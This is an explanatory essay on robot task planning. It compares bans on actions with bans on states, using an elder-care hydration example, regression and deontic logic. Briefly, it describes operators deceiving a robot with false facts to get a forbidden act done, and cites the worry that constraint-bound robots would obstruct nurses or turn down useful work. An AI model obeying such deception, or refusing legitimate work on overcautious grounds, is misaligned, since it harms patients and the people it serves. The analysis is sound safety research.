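# Forbidding states instead of actions in robot task plans, and testing whether a goal entails a forbidden state

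## States, actions and goals in a robot's task planner

An elder-care robot helps a largely immobile person with daily tasks such as eating and taking medicine. Whoever sets up such a robot can restrict it by listing actions it must not take or states it must not bring about, such as the patient becoming dehydrated. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) argued that the list of states is often easier to write, but that the robot must then reason formally about whether a goal implies one of those states, and this reasoning might never end.

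Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, were extending DIARC, the control software that Scheutz's laboratory develops for its robots. DIARC's Action Manager component carried out scripts, which are sequences of actions that achieve some state. With the extension, a script could specify the state to reach instead of the actions to take, and a set of impermissible states could be supplied with it. "State" and "goal" are terms from automated planning, the branch of AI that develops programs to find a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and "implies" is a term from logic.

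*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces AI planning to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI, solved its problems with a planner named STRIPS, which the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971. Planners still describe actions in much the way STRIPS did.

### States and actions

A planner works from a fixed list of features of the world, and a state gives each feature a value. A fact is one feature with one value, such as "the door is locked". Aiello and Georgievski use a household with three features: whether the person is in or out, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked or open. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The number of states grows quickly with the number of features. In *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a chapter of artint.info's online AI textbook, a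 robot carries coffee and mail between four places, and its five features give 64 states.

A state is complete only with respect to the list of features. In the household example, no state can describe a person as tired, because no feature records tiredness. This omission is deliberate. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, slides for the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, recommends leaving out whatever does not matter at the current level of abstraction. As a result, nobody can forbid a condition that the planner's vocabulary cannot express.

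An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To pick up coffee, the delivery robot must be at the coffee shop and must not already have coffee; afterwards it has coffee. Every basic feature that the effects leave out keeps its old value. The textbook calls this the STRIPS assumption. It means the designer doesn't have to write down that picking up coffee leaves the mail where it was, but if the designer forgets an effect, the planner will treat the affected fact as unchanged. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, describes how actions in DIARC can also have operating conditions, which must stay true while the action runs. If one of them fails, the robot cancels the action.

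Classical planning, the simplest form of planning, rests on strong assumptions. Nau lists a finite and static world, a single actor, no explicit time, no uncertainty about what an action will do, no outside events, and full knowledge of the present state. Such a model can't represent a nurse who walks in and unplugs something. Nau concedes that most real environments break these assumptions, but says this is acceptable if the resulting errors are infrequent and their consequences are not severe. The condition about severity matters here because people mostly forbid states whose consequences are severe.

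### Goals and plans

A goal is a condition the robot must make true. It usually fixes some features and leaves the rest unspecified, so many states can satisfy it. In the household example, the goal is that the person is outside with the keys. Two of the eight states satisfy it, one with the door locked and one with the door open.

A task plan is a sequence of actions leading from the present state to any state that satisfies the goal. Each action's preconditions must hold when its turn comes. If the person starts inside, without the keys and behind a locked door, then "get the keys, open the door, leave" is a plan. It leaves the door open, but it still satisfies the goal because the goal did not mention the door. A householder who objects could add "and the door is locked" to the goal, or forbid the state "nobody home and the door open", which means that it must never be true.

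In the textbook's terms, an achievement goal must be true in the final state, and a maintenance goal must be true in every state the robot passes through. The textbook notes that maintenance goals are often safety goals, about staying away from bad states. Maintaining a condition is the same as forbidding its negation, so maintaining "the door is locked" means forbidding "the door is not locked".

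A robot's instructions can specify either a state to reach or an action to perform. The Goal Manager (formerly the Action Manager) in the current DIARC code accepts both kinds, according to its documentation, Tufts HRI Lab's *Class GoalManagerComponent*.

### Domain rules and entailment

Domain rules are general statements about how some facts depend on others, and they hold in every possible state. One common kind of rule defines a new feature in terms of existing ones. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, distinguish basic variables, which actions change directly, from derived variables, whose values follow from rules that planning researchers call axioms. After every action, the planner sets all the derived variables to false and then applies the rules repeatedly until nothing changes, so a derived variable ends up true only if some rule makes it true.

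The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems, has had derived features since version 2.2. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of a planning competition, gives the main restriction on them, which is that no action may have a derived feature among its effects. An action can change a derived feature only indirectly, by changing the basic facts it is derived from.

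When Scheutz and Malle write that a goal "implies" a forbidden state, they mean that the goal entails it. A goal entails a condition if the condition is true in every state that satisfies both the goal and the domain rules. *Propositions* on artint.info, from the same textbook, gives an everyday example. Suppose a bird eats the apple, and the rule is that if a bird eats the apple, then the apple is eaten. Both can't be true unless the apple is eaten, so together they entail that it is. Now suppose it is night, and the rule is that if it is night and someone is in the room, the light switch is up. These don't entail that the switch is up, because the room might be empty.

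A single exception is enough to prevent entailment, however unlikely the exception is. If a condition is true in 99 of the 100 states that satisfy a goal, the goal does not entail it. A condition that the goal does not entail may still be true, so the switch may still be up.

Entailment also concerns one moment at a time. If the bird eats the apple in a state, the apple is eaten in that same state, not as a later consequence that a third party could still prevent.

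### A patient on a drip

Suppose the robot looks after a patient who is nil by mouth, which means that she must not take food or drink through the mouth. *Nil per os in the management of oropharyngeal dysphagia* (Cimoli, Gibney and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons. Patients fast before surgery because anaesthetic drugs weaken the gag and cough reflexes that keep stomach contents out of the lungs, and clinicians also order fasting for people who cannot swallow safely. Professional societies recommend two hours without clear fluids before an operation, but hospitals often keep hip-fracture patients fasting completely for eight, twelve or more hours, according to *Perioperative management of trochanteric femoral fractures* (2026). A patient who is nil by mouth can get fluid from a drip into a vein.

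Four letters cover the facts that matter:

- N: the patient is nil by mouth.
- D: the patient drinks.
- L: a drip is connected.
- W: the patient is without fluid.

Two domain rules link them. In the notation, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "implies" and ↔ means "exactly when".

- N → ¬D: if the patient is nil by mouth, she does not drink.
- W ↔ (¬D ∧ ¬L): she is without fluid exactly when she does not drink and no drip is connected.

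The forbidden condition is W. A state is forbidden, or "impermissible" in Scheutz and Malle's term, if W is true in it.

N, D and L can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The first rule removes the two in which the patient is nil by mouth and drinks anyway. The second rule settles W in the remaining six:

| N (nil by mouth) | D (drinks) | L (drip connected) | W (without fluid) |
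| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | yes |

So two of the six possible states are forbidden. (The first rule only works in one direction. A patient who is not nil by mouth may drink or not, as the last four rows show.)

The robot has two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
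| --- | --- | --- |
| disconnect the drip | L | ¬L |
| give water | ¬N | D |

In the first row, the patient is nil by mouth and the drip is running. The robot can disconnect the drip because L is true. Doing so makes L false and, by the STRIPS assumption, leaves N and D unchanged. The planner then recomputes W, which is now true because D and L are both false, so the robot has brought about a forbidden state. W is not listed as an effect of "disconnect the drip", and under PDDL's restriction it could not be, because it is a derived feature. Someone who searched the robot's list of actions for one whose effect is "the patient is without fluid" would therefore not find one.

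The other rule, N → ¬D, needs different treatment because D is an effect of "give water". D therefore has to be a basic feature, which a planner's axioms cannot set. The precondition ¬N keeps the rule true by stopping the robot from giving water to a patient who is nil by mouth. Nau illustrates the general point with the example of a container that is on a robot whose cargo is empty. A planner's vocabulary allows nonsensical states like this one, but no plan will reach them if the designer has defined the starting state and the actions properly.

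The rule N → ¬D is then redundant for finding plans, but not for testing entailment, which covers every state that the written rules allow, whether or not a plan can reach it. Somebody might set the goal N ∧ ¬L, that the patient is nil by mouth with the drip disconnected, before she is due to leave for the operating theatre. Only the second row of the table satisfies this goal, and W is true there, so the goal entails the forbidden condition. Without the rule, a state in which she is nil by mouth and drinking would also satisfy the goal. W is false in that state, so the goal would no longer entail W. The goal ¬L alone does not entail W even with both rules in place, since the patient may be drinking.

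The example makes two simplifications. D stays true until an action makes it false, so it has to mean that the patient is taking fluids by mouth over the period in question, not that she once had a glass of water. The second rule treats drinking and the drip as the only sources of fluid. Cimoli and colleagues also mention tube feeding, and the rule would be wrong for a patient with a feeding tube, because W could be true while she was getting all the fluid she needed.

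Scheutz and Malle word their own example of an impermissible state positively, as "keep the patient hydrated". Read literally, this is a state to maintain, so the forbidden state is its negation, that the patient is not hydrated. W is not quite the same as that state, because W becomes true as soon as the drip comes out, whereas the body takes hours to become dehydrated. The review *Prevalence of low-intake dehydration in hospitalised older adults* uses a blood test for dehydration, with a threshold of 300 milliosmoles of dissolved particles per kilogram. In *Short‐term water deprivation attenuates the exercise pressor reflex in older female adults*, Watso, Robinson and colleagues (2020) had seven older women cut down their water over three days and then drink none for 16 hours. Their average reached 300, compared with 297 when they drank normally. In *Mild Dehydration Identification Using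 Machine Learning to Assess Autonomic Responses*, participants lost 1.78% of their body mass after a day of restricted fluids, which the researchers classed as mild dehydration. Frail patients may have less time, since Cimoli and colleagues warn that dehydration can develop quickly in older people.

A classical planner does not model the passage of time, so it cannot represent a patient becoming dehydrated over an afternoon. It can represent W because W changes at the same moment as the robot's action.

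## Forbidding outcomes compared with forbidding actions

Scheutz and Malle gave the Action Manager a way to forbid actions and then a way to forbid states. They expected a list of forbidden states to be easier to write than a list of forbidden actions, but that depends on what the list of actions would have to contain. The hydration example is small enough to list those actions in full.

### The two extensions

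In the version for actions, each script receives a set of impermissible actions when it starts. The set can vary with the context, so "disconnect the drip" could be in it on the morning of an operation and absent that afternoon. The Action Manager checks every action in the script against the set. When it finds a match, it proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for an alternative action that is not in the set. It may also ask the task planner for a completely new plan.
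2. If there is no alternative, it consults a moral reasoner, provided the robot has one, about whether to override the ban. An override might be warranted because leaving the action undone would be morally worse than doing it.
3. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

The action stays in the set after an override, so the ban still applies the next time. The Action Manager also stores a trace of the run, including where it generated alternatives and proposed overrides. Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) explain in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* that a robot that could not avoid violating a norm can use such traces to justify what it did.

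In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz starts with a robot that simply refuses forbidden actions and considers ways to fix the problems this causes. Such a robot may end up doing nothing, which can also be wrong. The designer could forbid inaction too, but then the robot has to do something else, which may also be forbidden. The designer could tell it to pick the best permissible action, but there may not be one. Picking the action with the highest utility doesn't help either, because the robot's utility function may not reflect how serious each violation is. Scheutz concludes that simple fixes are not enough. In the Action Manager, the moral reasoner has to handle the remaining case, where no option is permissible, but Scheutz and Malle do not specify how it would decide.

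Scheutz and Malle's own elder-care example is a case of this kind. A patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any, but the wireless connection is down. The robot knows the medication would be harmless. If "give medication" is in the forbidden set and nothing else relieves the pain, the moral reasoner has to decide whether leaving her in pain is worse than acting without permission. Scheutz and Malle sketch one solution. If "ought" implies "can", the robot can't be obliged to get permission when doing so is impossible, so it could drop that obligation and explain its reasoning to the supervisor afterwards.

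With the extension for states, the Action Manager checks whether a script's goal is in the set of impermissible states and whether it entails any state in that set. The second check is much harder. Both checks examine only the goal, so they would catch N ∧ ¬L (nil by mouth with the drip disconnected) but pass ¬L, even for a patient who isn't drinking.

A later version of DIARC forbids both actions and states. According to the architecture overview by Scheutz and colleagues, before the robot performs an action, it checks that the action is not forbidden and would not lead to a forbidden state.

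### Counting what a list of actions would need

Scheutz and Malle also argue that specifying states is closer to how people give commands. For example, people tell a carer to keep a patient hydrated without listing every way to do it.

Listing forbidden states instead of forbidden actions seems to save a huge amount of work. A robot with twenty actions has 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible five-step sequences. Adding one more action raises the total to 21⁵ = 4,084,101, so the designer would have 884,101 new sequences to vet.

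But nobody would write such a list. Many of the sequences are impossible, since the robot can't disconnect the same drip five times in a row. More importantly, Scheutz and Malle's set contains single actions, so it has at most twenty entries for this robot.

The short list can't be right, as the hydration example shows. The robot can disconnect the drip in three of the six possible states. In two of them the patient is not drinking, so disconnecting leaves her without fluid. In the third she is drinking, so disconnecting is harmless. If the list forbids disconnecting the drip, the robot will never remove one that isn't needed, but leaving the action off the list could let the robot deprive her of fluid. Changing the list from script to script helps only partly, because a patient who was drinking when the script started may have stopped by the time the robot reaches for the drip.

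So the ban needs a condition attached, and regression supplies it. Regression means computing what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. For W (the patient is without fluid) and "disconnect the drip", it goes like this:

- By definition, W ↔ (¬D ∧ ¬L).
- After the action, L is false and D keeps its old value.
- Replacing L with "false" gives ¬D ∧ ¬false, which is just ¬D.

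W will therefore be true after the robot disconnects the drip if and only if the patient was not drinking beforehand. The conditional ban is "do not disconnect the drip when the patient is not drinking". N no longer appears in the formula. Someone writing the ban by hand might well have written "not when the patient is nil by mouth", because that case comes to mind, and would have missed the patient who is allowed to drink but doesn't.

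The same calculation works for any other action. Suppose the robot can also move the patient to a chair that the drip line doesn't reach, and can start a fast by clearing away her drinks and putting up a nil-by-mouth sign.

| Action | Effects | W is true afterwards exactly when | Resulting ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| disconnect the drip | ¬L | ¬D | not when she is not drinking |
| move her to the chair | ¬L | ¬D | not when she is not drinking |
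| start a fast | N, ¬D | ¬L | not when no drip is connected |
| give water | D | never | none |

One forbidden condition produces three conditional bans. If the designer adds another action, the planner can regress W through it too, so nobody has to revisit a list of bans.

Each ban applies to a single step, but together the bans cover sequences of any length. Suppose a patient is drinking and has a drip. Disconnecting the drip or starting a fast is harmless alone, but doing both leaves her without fluid. If the robot disconnects the drip first, the ban on starting a fast applies because no drip is connected, and if it starts the fast first, the ban on disconnecting the drip applies. The state before each step records whatever matters about the earlier steps, so at most twenty conditional bans cover all 3.2 million sequences.

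The fair comparison is therefore between one forbidden condition and up to twenty conditional bans. This is a much smaller saving than the count of sequences suggests, though it grows with the number of actions. But regression works only if somebody has written down the effects of each action and the rule that defines W. A planner needs the effects anyway, but writing the rule for W is extra work. That rule connects an ordinary effect like "the drip is disconnected" with harm. Scheutz calls it particularly difficult to tell whether an action's "morally innocuous post-condition" implies a moral violation.

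### The robot that goes straight

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), uses a deliberately simple imagined case to show what happens when nobody has written that connection down. A robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans, and its only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away. The robot refuses the command "knock down the red tower". The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans.

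An extra inference rule, that going straight with a tower directly ahead destroys the tower, would fix this case but miss others, since the red tower might be hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. Each new ability adds more cases, and Briggs expects the programmer's task to become "a nightmare" if the robot can also throw things, move towers or repaint them. Even if someone wrote all the rules, the robot would have to work through a combinatorial explosion of possible tricks before doing anything.

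I think this supports a weaker conclusion than forbidding states. A ban on "the red tower is down" applies whichever command brings the tower down, but Briggs's robot would fail under that ban too. The robot's model doesn't include "the tower falls" among the effects of going straight, so regression would not reveal a problem with the command.

 A ban on states spares the designer from listing commands, but not from describing what the commands do.

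Briggs's operator also lies to the robot about the facts, saying that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the owner has given the red tower away. A robot that believes everything it hears then knocks the tower down. Any ban that depends on the state of the world is open to this kind of deception, including the conditional bans in the table above. A visitor could get the drip disconnected by telling the robot that the patient has been drinking all morning. An unconditional ban on touching the drip would prevent this, but the robot would also leave unneeded drips in place.

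### Reaction rules and state rules

The planner Tumato has been used to forbid both actions and outcomes on the same robot. Hoang Tung Dinh and colleagues designed it to work out in advance what a robot should do in every state it might be in. Their version had only reaction rules, which require or forbid a particular action under a stated condition. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, added state rules, which constrain the states the robot's actions may lead to.

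Their robot carries workpieces around a demonstration factory and has a conveyor belt on top. The belt must not run while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, because it could drop a workpiece near people. With reaction rules, they wrote:

- In the corridor or at the charger with the belt on, stop the belt.
- In the corridor or at the charger with the belt off, do not receive or deliver a workpiece, since both actions start the belt.
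- With the belt on, do not move to the corridor, to the charger or to workstation 1.

Workstation 1 is on the list because the robot may find it occupied and get stuck in the corridor with the belt running. The designer has to foresee this and update the rules whenever a new action could start the belt or move the robot. The specification ends its list with the comment "And probably more rules". The whole list can be replaced by one state rule that the belt must be off if the robot is in the corridor or at the charger.

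The planner applies this rule much as regression would. It allows an action in a state only if every possible effect of the action satisfies the state rules. These effects include the failures the designer expects, such as a workpiece jamming. The planner also accounts for actions that overlap. If the robot is at workstation 2 with the belt running, and it starts driving at the same time as it starts to stop the belt, it might reach the corridor before the belt stops. The planner therefore has it stop the belt first.

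*LTL Semantics for Tumato* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) formally defines the two kinds of rule in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a sequence of states. A reaction rule that forbids an action becomes "always, if *c* is true, the robot does not do *a*". A state rule becomes "always, *b* is true in the next state", and it must hold for every possible outcome of the next action. The planner has no counterpart to the Action Manager's override and produces no behaviour if it can't guarantee safety.

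In the 2023 paper's example, which has 32 states and 8 actions, the planner needed two to three seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. With state rules, it started with 518 constraints and ended with 5,266, slightly more than with reaction rules but of the same order of magnitude. A larger model, with 2,688 states and 18 actions, took about 75 seconds. These times are acceptable for a planner that runs before the robot starts.

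The saving in human effort is less well supported. Vermaelen and Holvoet write that forbidding states takes an order of magnitude fewer rules, but they give no count, and their example replaces three rules with one. Even those three are more than the robot needs if it starts in a permitted state. Receiving and delivering already require it to be at a workstation, so the rule against doing either in the corridor can never apply. Regressing the state rule through all eight actions leaves only one ban that matters, on moving to the corridor while the belt is on. The hand-written list is longer because its author was guarding against actions that might be added later. Easier maintenance, rather than a shorter list, is therefore a good reason to prefer the state rule.

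A later experiment does not settle Scheutz and Malle's claim either. For *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (2025), Vermaelen and Holvoet had participants with varying experience in computer science program robot behaviour by hand, and compared the results with Tumato's. The hand-written programs lacked the planner's safety guarantees, but nobody in the study wrote the same restriction both as reaction rules and as a state rule, which would be needed to test the claim.

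### When the action itself is the problem

Some actions seem wrong whatever they lead to. In the elder-care example, the medication would relieve the patient's pain and do her no harm, so a list of forbidden medical outcomes would not stop the robot from giving it. The supervisor's rule forbids the act of giving medication without permission.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, build this idea into a planner's vocabulary. They give every action and every fact a number for its moral value, and the two need not agree, so an action can be bad even if all its effects are good. They illustrate the point with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander pulls a lever that diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. In the other, the bystander pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the tram. One person dies and five survive in both,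 so a ban on deaths can't tell them apart. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. Under their deontological principle, which rejects any plan that contains an action with a negative value, pulling is permissible and pushing is not. (They also formalise another way to separate the cases, which is that only the footbridge plan uses the man's death as a means.)

Action bans are also quick to check. A program can go through a finished plan once and look up each action, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against their do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their principle counts a harm against the plan if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided it. A plan with five actions has 32 subsets of actions to consider, and a plan with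 twenty has over a million.

A program can also quickly check whether a given plan violates a plain ban on states in which W is true, by simulating the plan and evaluating W after each step. The do-no-harm check takes a lot of computation because it must determine whether the robot's own actions made the difference, so this result doesn't count against forbidding states in general.

A stronger argument for action bans is that robots cannot predict everything they cause. Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat sitting on it. The cat jumps off in fright and sprains its ankle. Forbidding the robot to start while something is sitting on it would have prevented the injury, but forbidding the state "the cat is injured" would not, because the robot does not know that starting its motor can injure a cat.

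The hydration example has the same weakness. Suppose moving the bed can pull out the drip line, but the designer forgot to list this effect. Under the STRIPS assumption, the planner treats the drip as still connected after the move, so it doesn't detect that the move could lead to W. A nurse who has seen a line come out can tell the robot not to move the bed while a drip is connected. She has to know the action is dangerous, but she doesn't have to explain the mechanism in the planner's vocabulary. Tumato's lists of possible failures address part of this problem, but only for failures that somebody has thought of.

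### What ought to be and what ought to be done

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, distinguishes between what ought to be and what ought to be done. "The patient ought to have fluid" is about a state of affairs, without specifying who must bring it about. "The robot ought not to disconnect the drip" is about an agent and an action. Scheutz and Malle use the same symbol, O for "obligatory", for both kinds, as in O¬harm, which is about a state, and O*administer*, which is about an action.

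Rules about actions can conflict with rules about outcomes if we assume that whatever an obligatory action necessarily leads to is also obligatory. Suppose a robot must obey orders and must not leave a patient without fluid, and someone orders it to disconnect her drip while she isn't drinking. Disconnecting the drip necessarily leaves her without fluid, so that outcome is both obligatory and forbidden.

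John-Jules Meyer proposed a way to define one kind of "ought" in terms of the other. The idea builds on earlier work by Alan Ross Anderson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes the general approach as reducing deontic notions to modal ones, such as necessity, plus a special constant. The constant in Meyer's *A different approach to deontic logic* (1988) stands for "trouble", and logicians usually write it V, for violation. Meyer combined it with dynamic logic, in which [α]V means that V is true after every execution of the action α. The definition of a forbidden action is then

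F(α) ↔ [α]V

An action is forbidden exactly when every way of performing it leads to a violation state. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

This is close to the regression above. With W in place of V and "disconnect the drip" in place of α, the formula [α]W is true wherever the drip is connected and the patient is not drinking. It is also true wherever no drip is connected, because the action then has no executions and a statement about all of them is trivially true. Disconnecting therefore counts as forbidden even where it is merely impossible.

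Meyer's definition forbids an action only if every execution of it leads to a violation, which causes another difficulty when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose the connector sometimes sticks and the drip stays in. Trying to disconnect the drip then doesn't always leave the patient without fluid, so the definition permits the attempt. The alternative is to forbid an action if at least one execution leads to a violation. Tumato treats its state rules this way, which is safer for a patient. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* finds that both versions lead to implausible theorems.

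The reduction lets a designer express a ban on an action as a ban on a state, by making V true after the action simply because the robot performed it. V marks only that a violation has taken place, not what was bad about it, so the reduction does not show that forbidding states is the more basic notion. Regression translates in the other direction, from bans on states to bans on actions. The choice between them therefore depends more on what the designer can foresee and what the robot can predict than on logic.

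Later work stopped trying to express every prohibition through states alone. *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (Meyer, 2019), a review of three decades of research, describes systems that mark transitions as well as states as red or green. In such a system, giving the patient her medication without permission can be a red transition that ends in a green state.

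## What a forbidden state requires when the robot did not cause it

Banning an action restricts only the robot, but banning the state W (the patient is without fluid) covers everything that could leave her without fluid, including what other people do. "W must never hold" is therefore a stronger requirement than "do not cause W". The two are equivalent only if W is false when the robot starts and nobody else changes anything, and neither condition is safe to assume on a hospital ward.

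### Three patients without fluid

Suppose a patient who is allowed to drink, and has no drip, puts down her glass and refuses any more. D becomes false and W becomes true. The robot did not cause W, but if the ban literally means that W must never be true, the robot has failed. Its only remedy is "give water". The model has no fact for whether a patient agrees to drink, so the planner predicts that this will work on anyone who is not nil by mouth. A robot that took the ban literally would therefore keep trying to make her drink.

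Suppose a nurse disconnects the drip of a patient who is nil by mouth. W is true again, but this time the robot can't make it false, because it isn't allowed to give the patient water and has no action for connecting a drip. It could have kept W false only by stopping the nurse, who may have been replacing a blocked line.

Finally, suppose a patient is already without fluid when the robot arrives. She is allowed to drink but isn't drinking, and she has no drip. Giving her water would help. But in the kind of planning studied in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a forbidden condition must be false in every state along the plan, including the starting state. If being without fluid is forbidden, every plan is invalid, including giving her water and doing nothing, so the planner finds no solution.

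Tumato's state rules apply only from the next state onwards, so the robot could give the person water at once. It couldn't fetch a glass first, because she would still be without fluid after that step.

The bans that regression produces have the same flaw. Opening the curtains affects neither D nor L, so W is true afterwards exactly when it was true before. Regression therefore bans opening the curtains when she is without fluid, and it produces a similar ban for almost everything else the robot can do. To forbid only causing W, the designer can make each ban apply only when W is false beforehand. The ban on opening the curtains then disappears, and the ban on starting a fast, which applied whenever no drip was connected, now applies only when no drip is connected and she is drinking.

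### Comparing with the starting state

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, built a similar restriction into the prohibition itself. They mainly formalised the first half of the law in their title, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their two constraints, dont-disturb and restore, each take a condition C worth preserving, so the hydration ban becomes dont-disturb(¬W). Let s₀ be the starting state, sⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action, and sₙ the final state.

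- A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, whenever C is true in s₀, C is also true in every sⱼ from s₁ to sₙ.
- A plan for the goal G satisfies restore(C) if, whenever C is true in s₀, either C is true in sₙ or G entails ¬C.

C can contain variables, in which case the definitions apply separately to each assignment of values to them. On a ward with several patients, the robot must protect each patient who has fluid at the start, even if another patient already has none.

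If the robot finds the patient already without fluid, her condition no longer makes every plan invalid. Since ¬W is false in s₀, the robot has nothing to preserve. But the constraint doesn't require the robot to help her. It even allows the robot to give her water and then start a fast, because it applies only if she had fluid in the starting state.

Comparing with the starting state also prevents dont-disturb constraints from contradicting each other, because a robot that does nothing satisfies them all. Weld and Etzioni point out that, by contrast, no program can decide in every case whether a set of ordinary constraints on behaviour, written in first-order logic, is consistent.

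Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the robot's goals and the goals above restore. If a program can free up disk space only by deleting irreplaceable files, it should refuse. If carrying out an order would merely leave a file uncompressed, the order wins. The clause "G entails ¬C" in the definition of restore expresses this lower rank, and it is an entailment test like Scheutz and Malle's. Under the hydration rules, the goal N ∧ ¬L (nil by mouth with the drip disconnected) entails W. It would therefore cancel restore(¬W), whereas dont-disturb(¬W) would make the robot refuse the goal. (Weld and Etzioni themselves exclude domain rules and have each action list all its effects. In their system, a goal would have to contradict the constraint without help from such rules.)

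A nurse might well tell the robot that the drip may come out for a few minutes but must go back in, whatever else it has been told to do. Neither constraint quite fits this instruction, because under dont-disturb(¬W) the drip could not come out at all, and under restore(¬W) a goal could override putting it back.

The planner enforces dont-disturb while it builds the plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each constraint. In terms of basic facts, ¬W is D ∨ L, where ∨ means "or". The effect ¬L breaks this if D is false, which is the condition that regression gave. When an effect threatens a constraint, the planner has four options:

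- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. Moving a patient to the chair makes L false, but if she had no drip to begin with, nothing changes.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false. If moving the bed pulls out the drip only when the drip stand's wheels are locked, the robot unlocks them first.
- Evade it, by making the effect harmless. The robot gets her drinking before it disconnects the drip.
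- Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

For a patient who is nil by mouth and on a drip, the planner can only refuse to disconnect the drip, because it was connected at the start, disconnecting it always makes L false, and she can't drink. Each comparison is quick, since its time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. The whole search may become faster or slower, and if the planner has to refuse many actions, it may search much deeper or never stop.

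Restore constraints require a second round of planning. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds cleanup goals and abandons any it can't achieve. Suppose the constraint is restore(L) and the robot can take the patient to a scan either in a wheelchair, with the drip out, or in her bed, with the drip running. If the planner happens to choose the wheelchair in the first round, it can't restore the drip in the second, because this robot can't connect one. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, where most actions were easy to reverse.

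### When other people act too

Weld and Etzioni assume that the robot is the only cause of change. Their definitions depend heavily on this assumption because they compare states regardless of who changed them. If a nurse takes out the drip halfway through the robot's plan, ¬W, which was true in s₀, becomes false. The plan therefore violates dont-disturb(¬W), even if the robot was only opening the curtains.

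Researchers who train agents to avoid side effects met the same difficulty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that measuring an agent's impact against the starting state works well where the agent is the only source of change. Where there are other sources, the agent is also penalised for irreversible changes it didn't cause, which leads it to interfere with them. On a ward, that could mean blocking the nurse. An alternative is to compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this comparison, partly because it doesn't penalise the agent for not acting. The robot is then not penalised for what the nurse did, but it is also not penalised for leaving a thirsty patient without water all day.

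To cover inaction, Weld and Etzioni consider giving each constraint an extra argument that specifies whom it applies to, which could be the robot, a named person or everyone. With dont-disturb(everyone, ¬W), the robot would try to stop both the nurse and the patient who puts down her glass. They point out that the robot doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo their work, and that it can't easily tell when they have finished. They expect that users would find such a robot "extremely annoying", and add that it might turn down useful work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

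*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) includes other agents in the planning problem and defines side effects by how a plan affects their agency. This gives the robot a reason not to obstruct the nurse, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when she leaves the patient without fluid.

### Judging the whole plan

The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues can separate the robot's part from the nurse's, because W counts against a plan only if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have avoided it. Their model includes events that occur at set times whatever the robot does, so a designer could schedule the nurse's visit as one of them. If the robot was opening the curtains when the nurse took out the drip, W would have occurred even without that action, so the plan is permissible. If the patient was drinking and the robot started a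 fast just before the nurse came, the plan is impermissible, because without the fast the patient would still be drinking.

The principle also rules out giving water and then starting a fast, which dont-disturb allowed for a patient who was without fluid at the start. It is more lenient in another respect, because it applies only to the final state, so a robot that could reconnect drips might take one out and put it back later. To prevent this, a designer can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true from then on.

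*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two accounts of harm. A decision harms someone on the counterfactual account if she would have been better off without it, and on the causal account if it is a cause of harm to her. The do-no-harm principle is counterfactual, so it can permit an action when the harm would have happened anyway. For example, if the robot disconnects a patient's drip one minute before a nurse would have done so, the principle permits the action because omitting it would not have helped the patient. Under the NESS test from law, which *AUDITA* (2026) adopts for auditing multi-agent systems, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the harm. The robot's action can therefore be a cause even though the nurse would have disconnected the drip a minute later.

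The principles give different verdicts on the same plan. Suppose a patient is nil by mouth with a drip running, and the goal is for her to be in the chair. The drip line doesn't reach the chair, so the plan "move her to the chair" ends with W true. Let being in the chair have a value of +3, W a value of −2, and the action and every other fact a value of 0.

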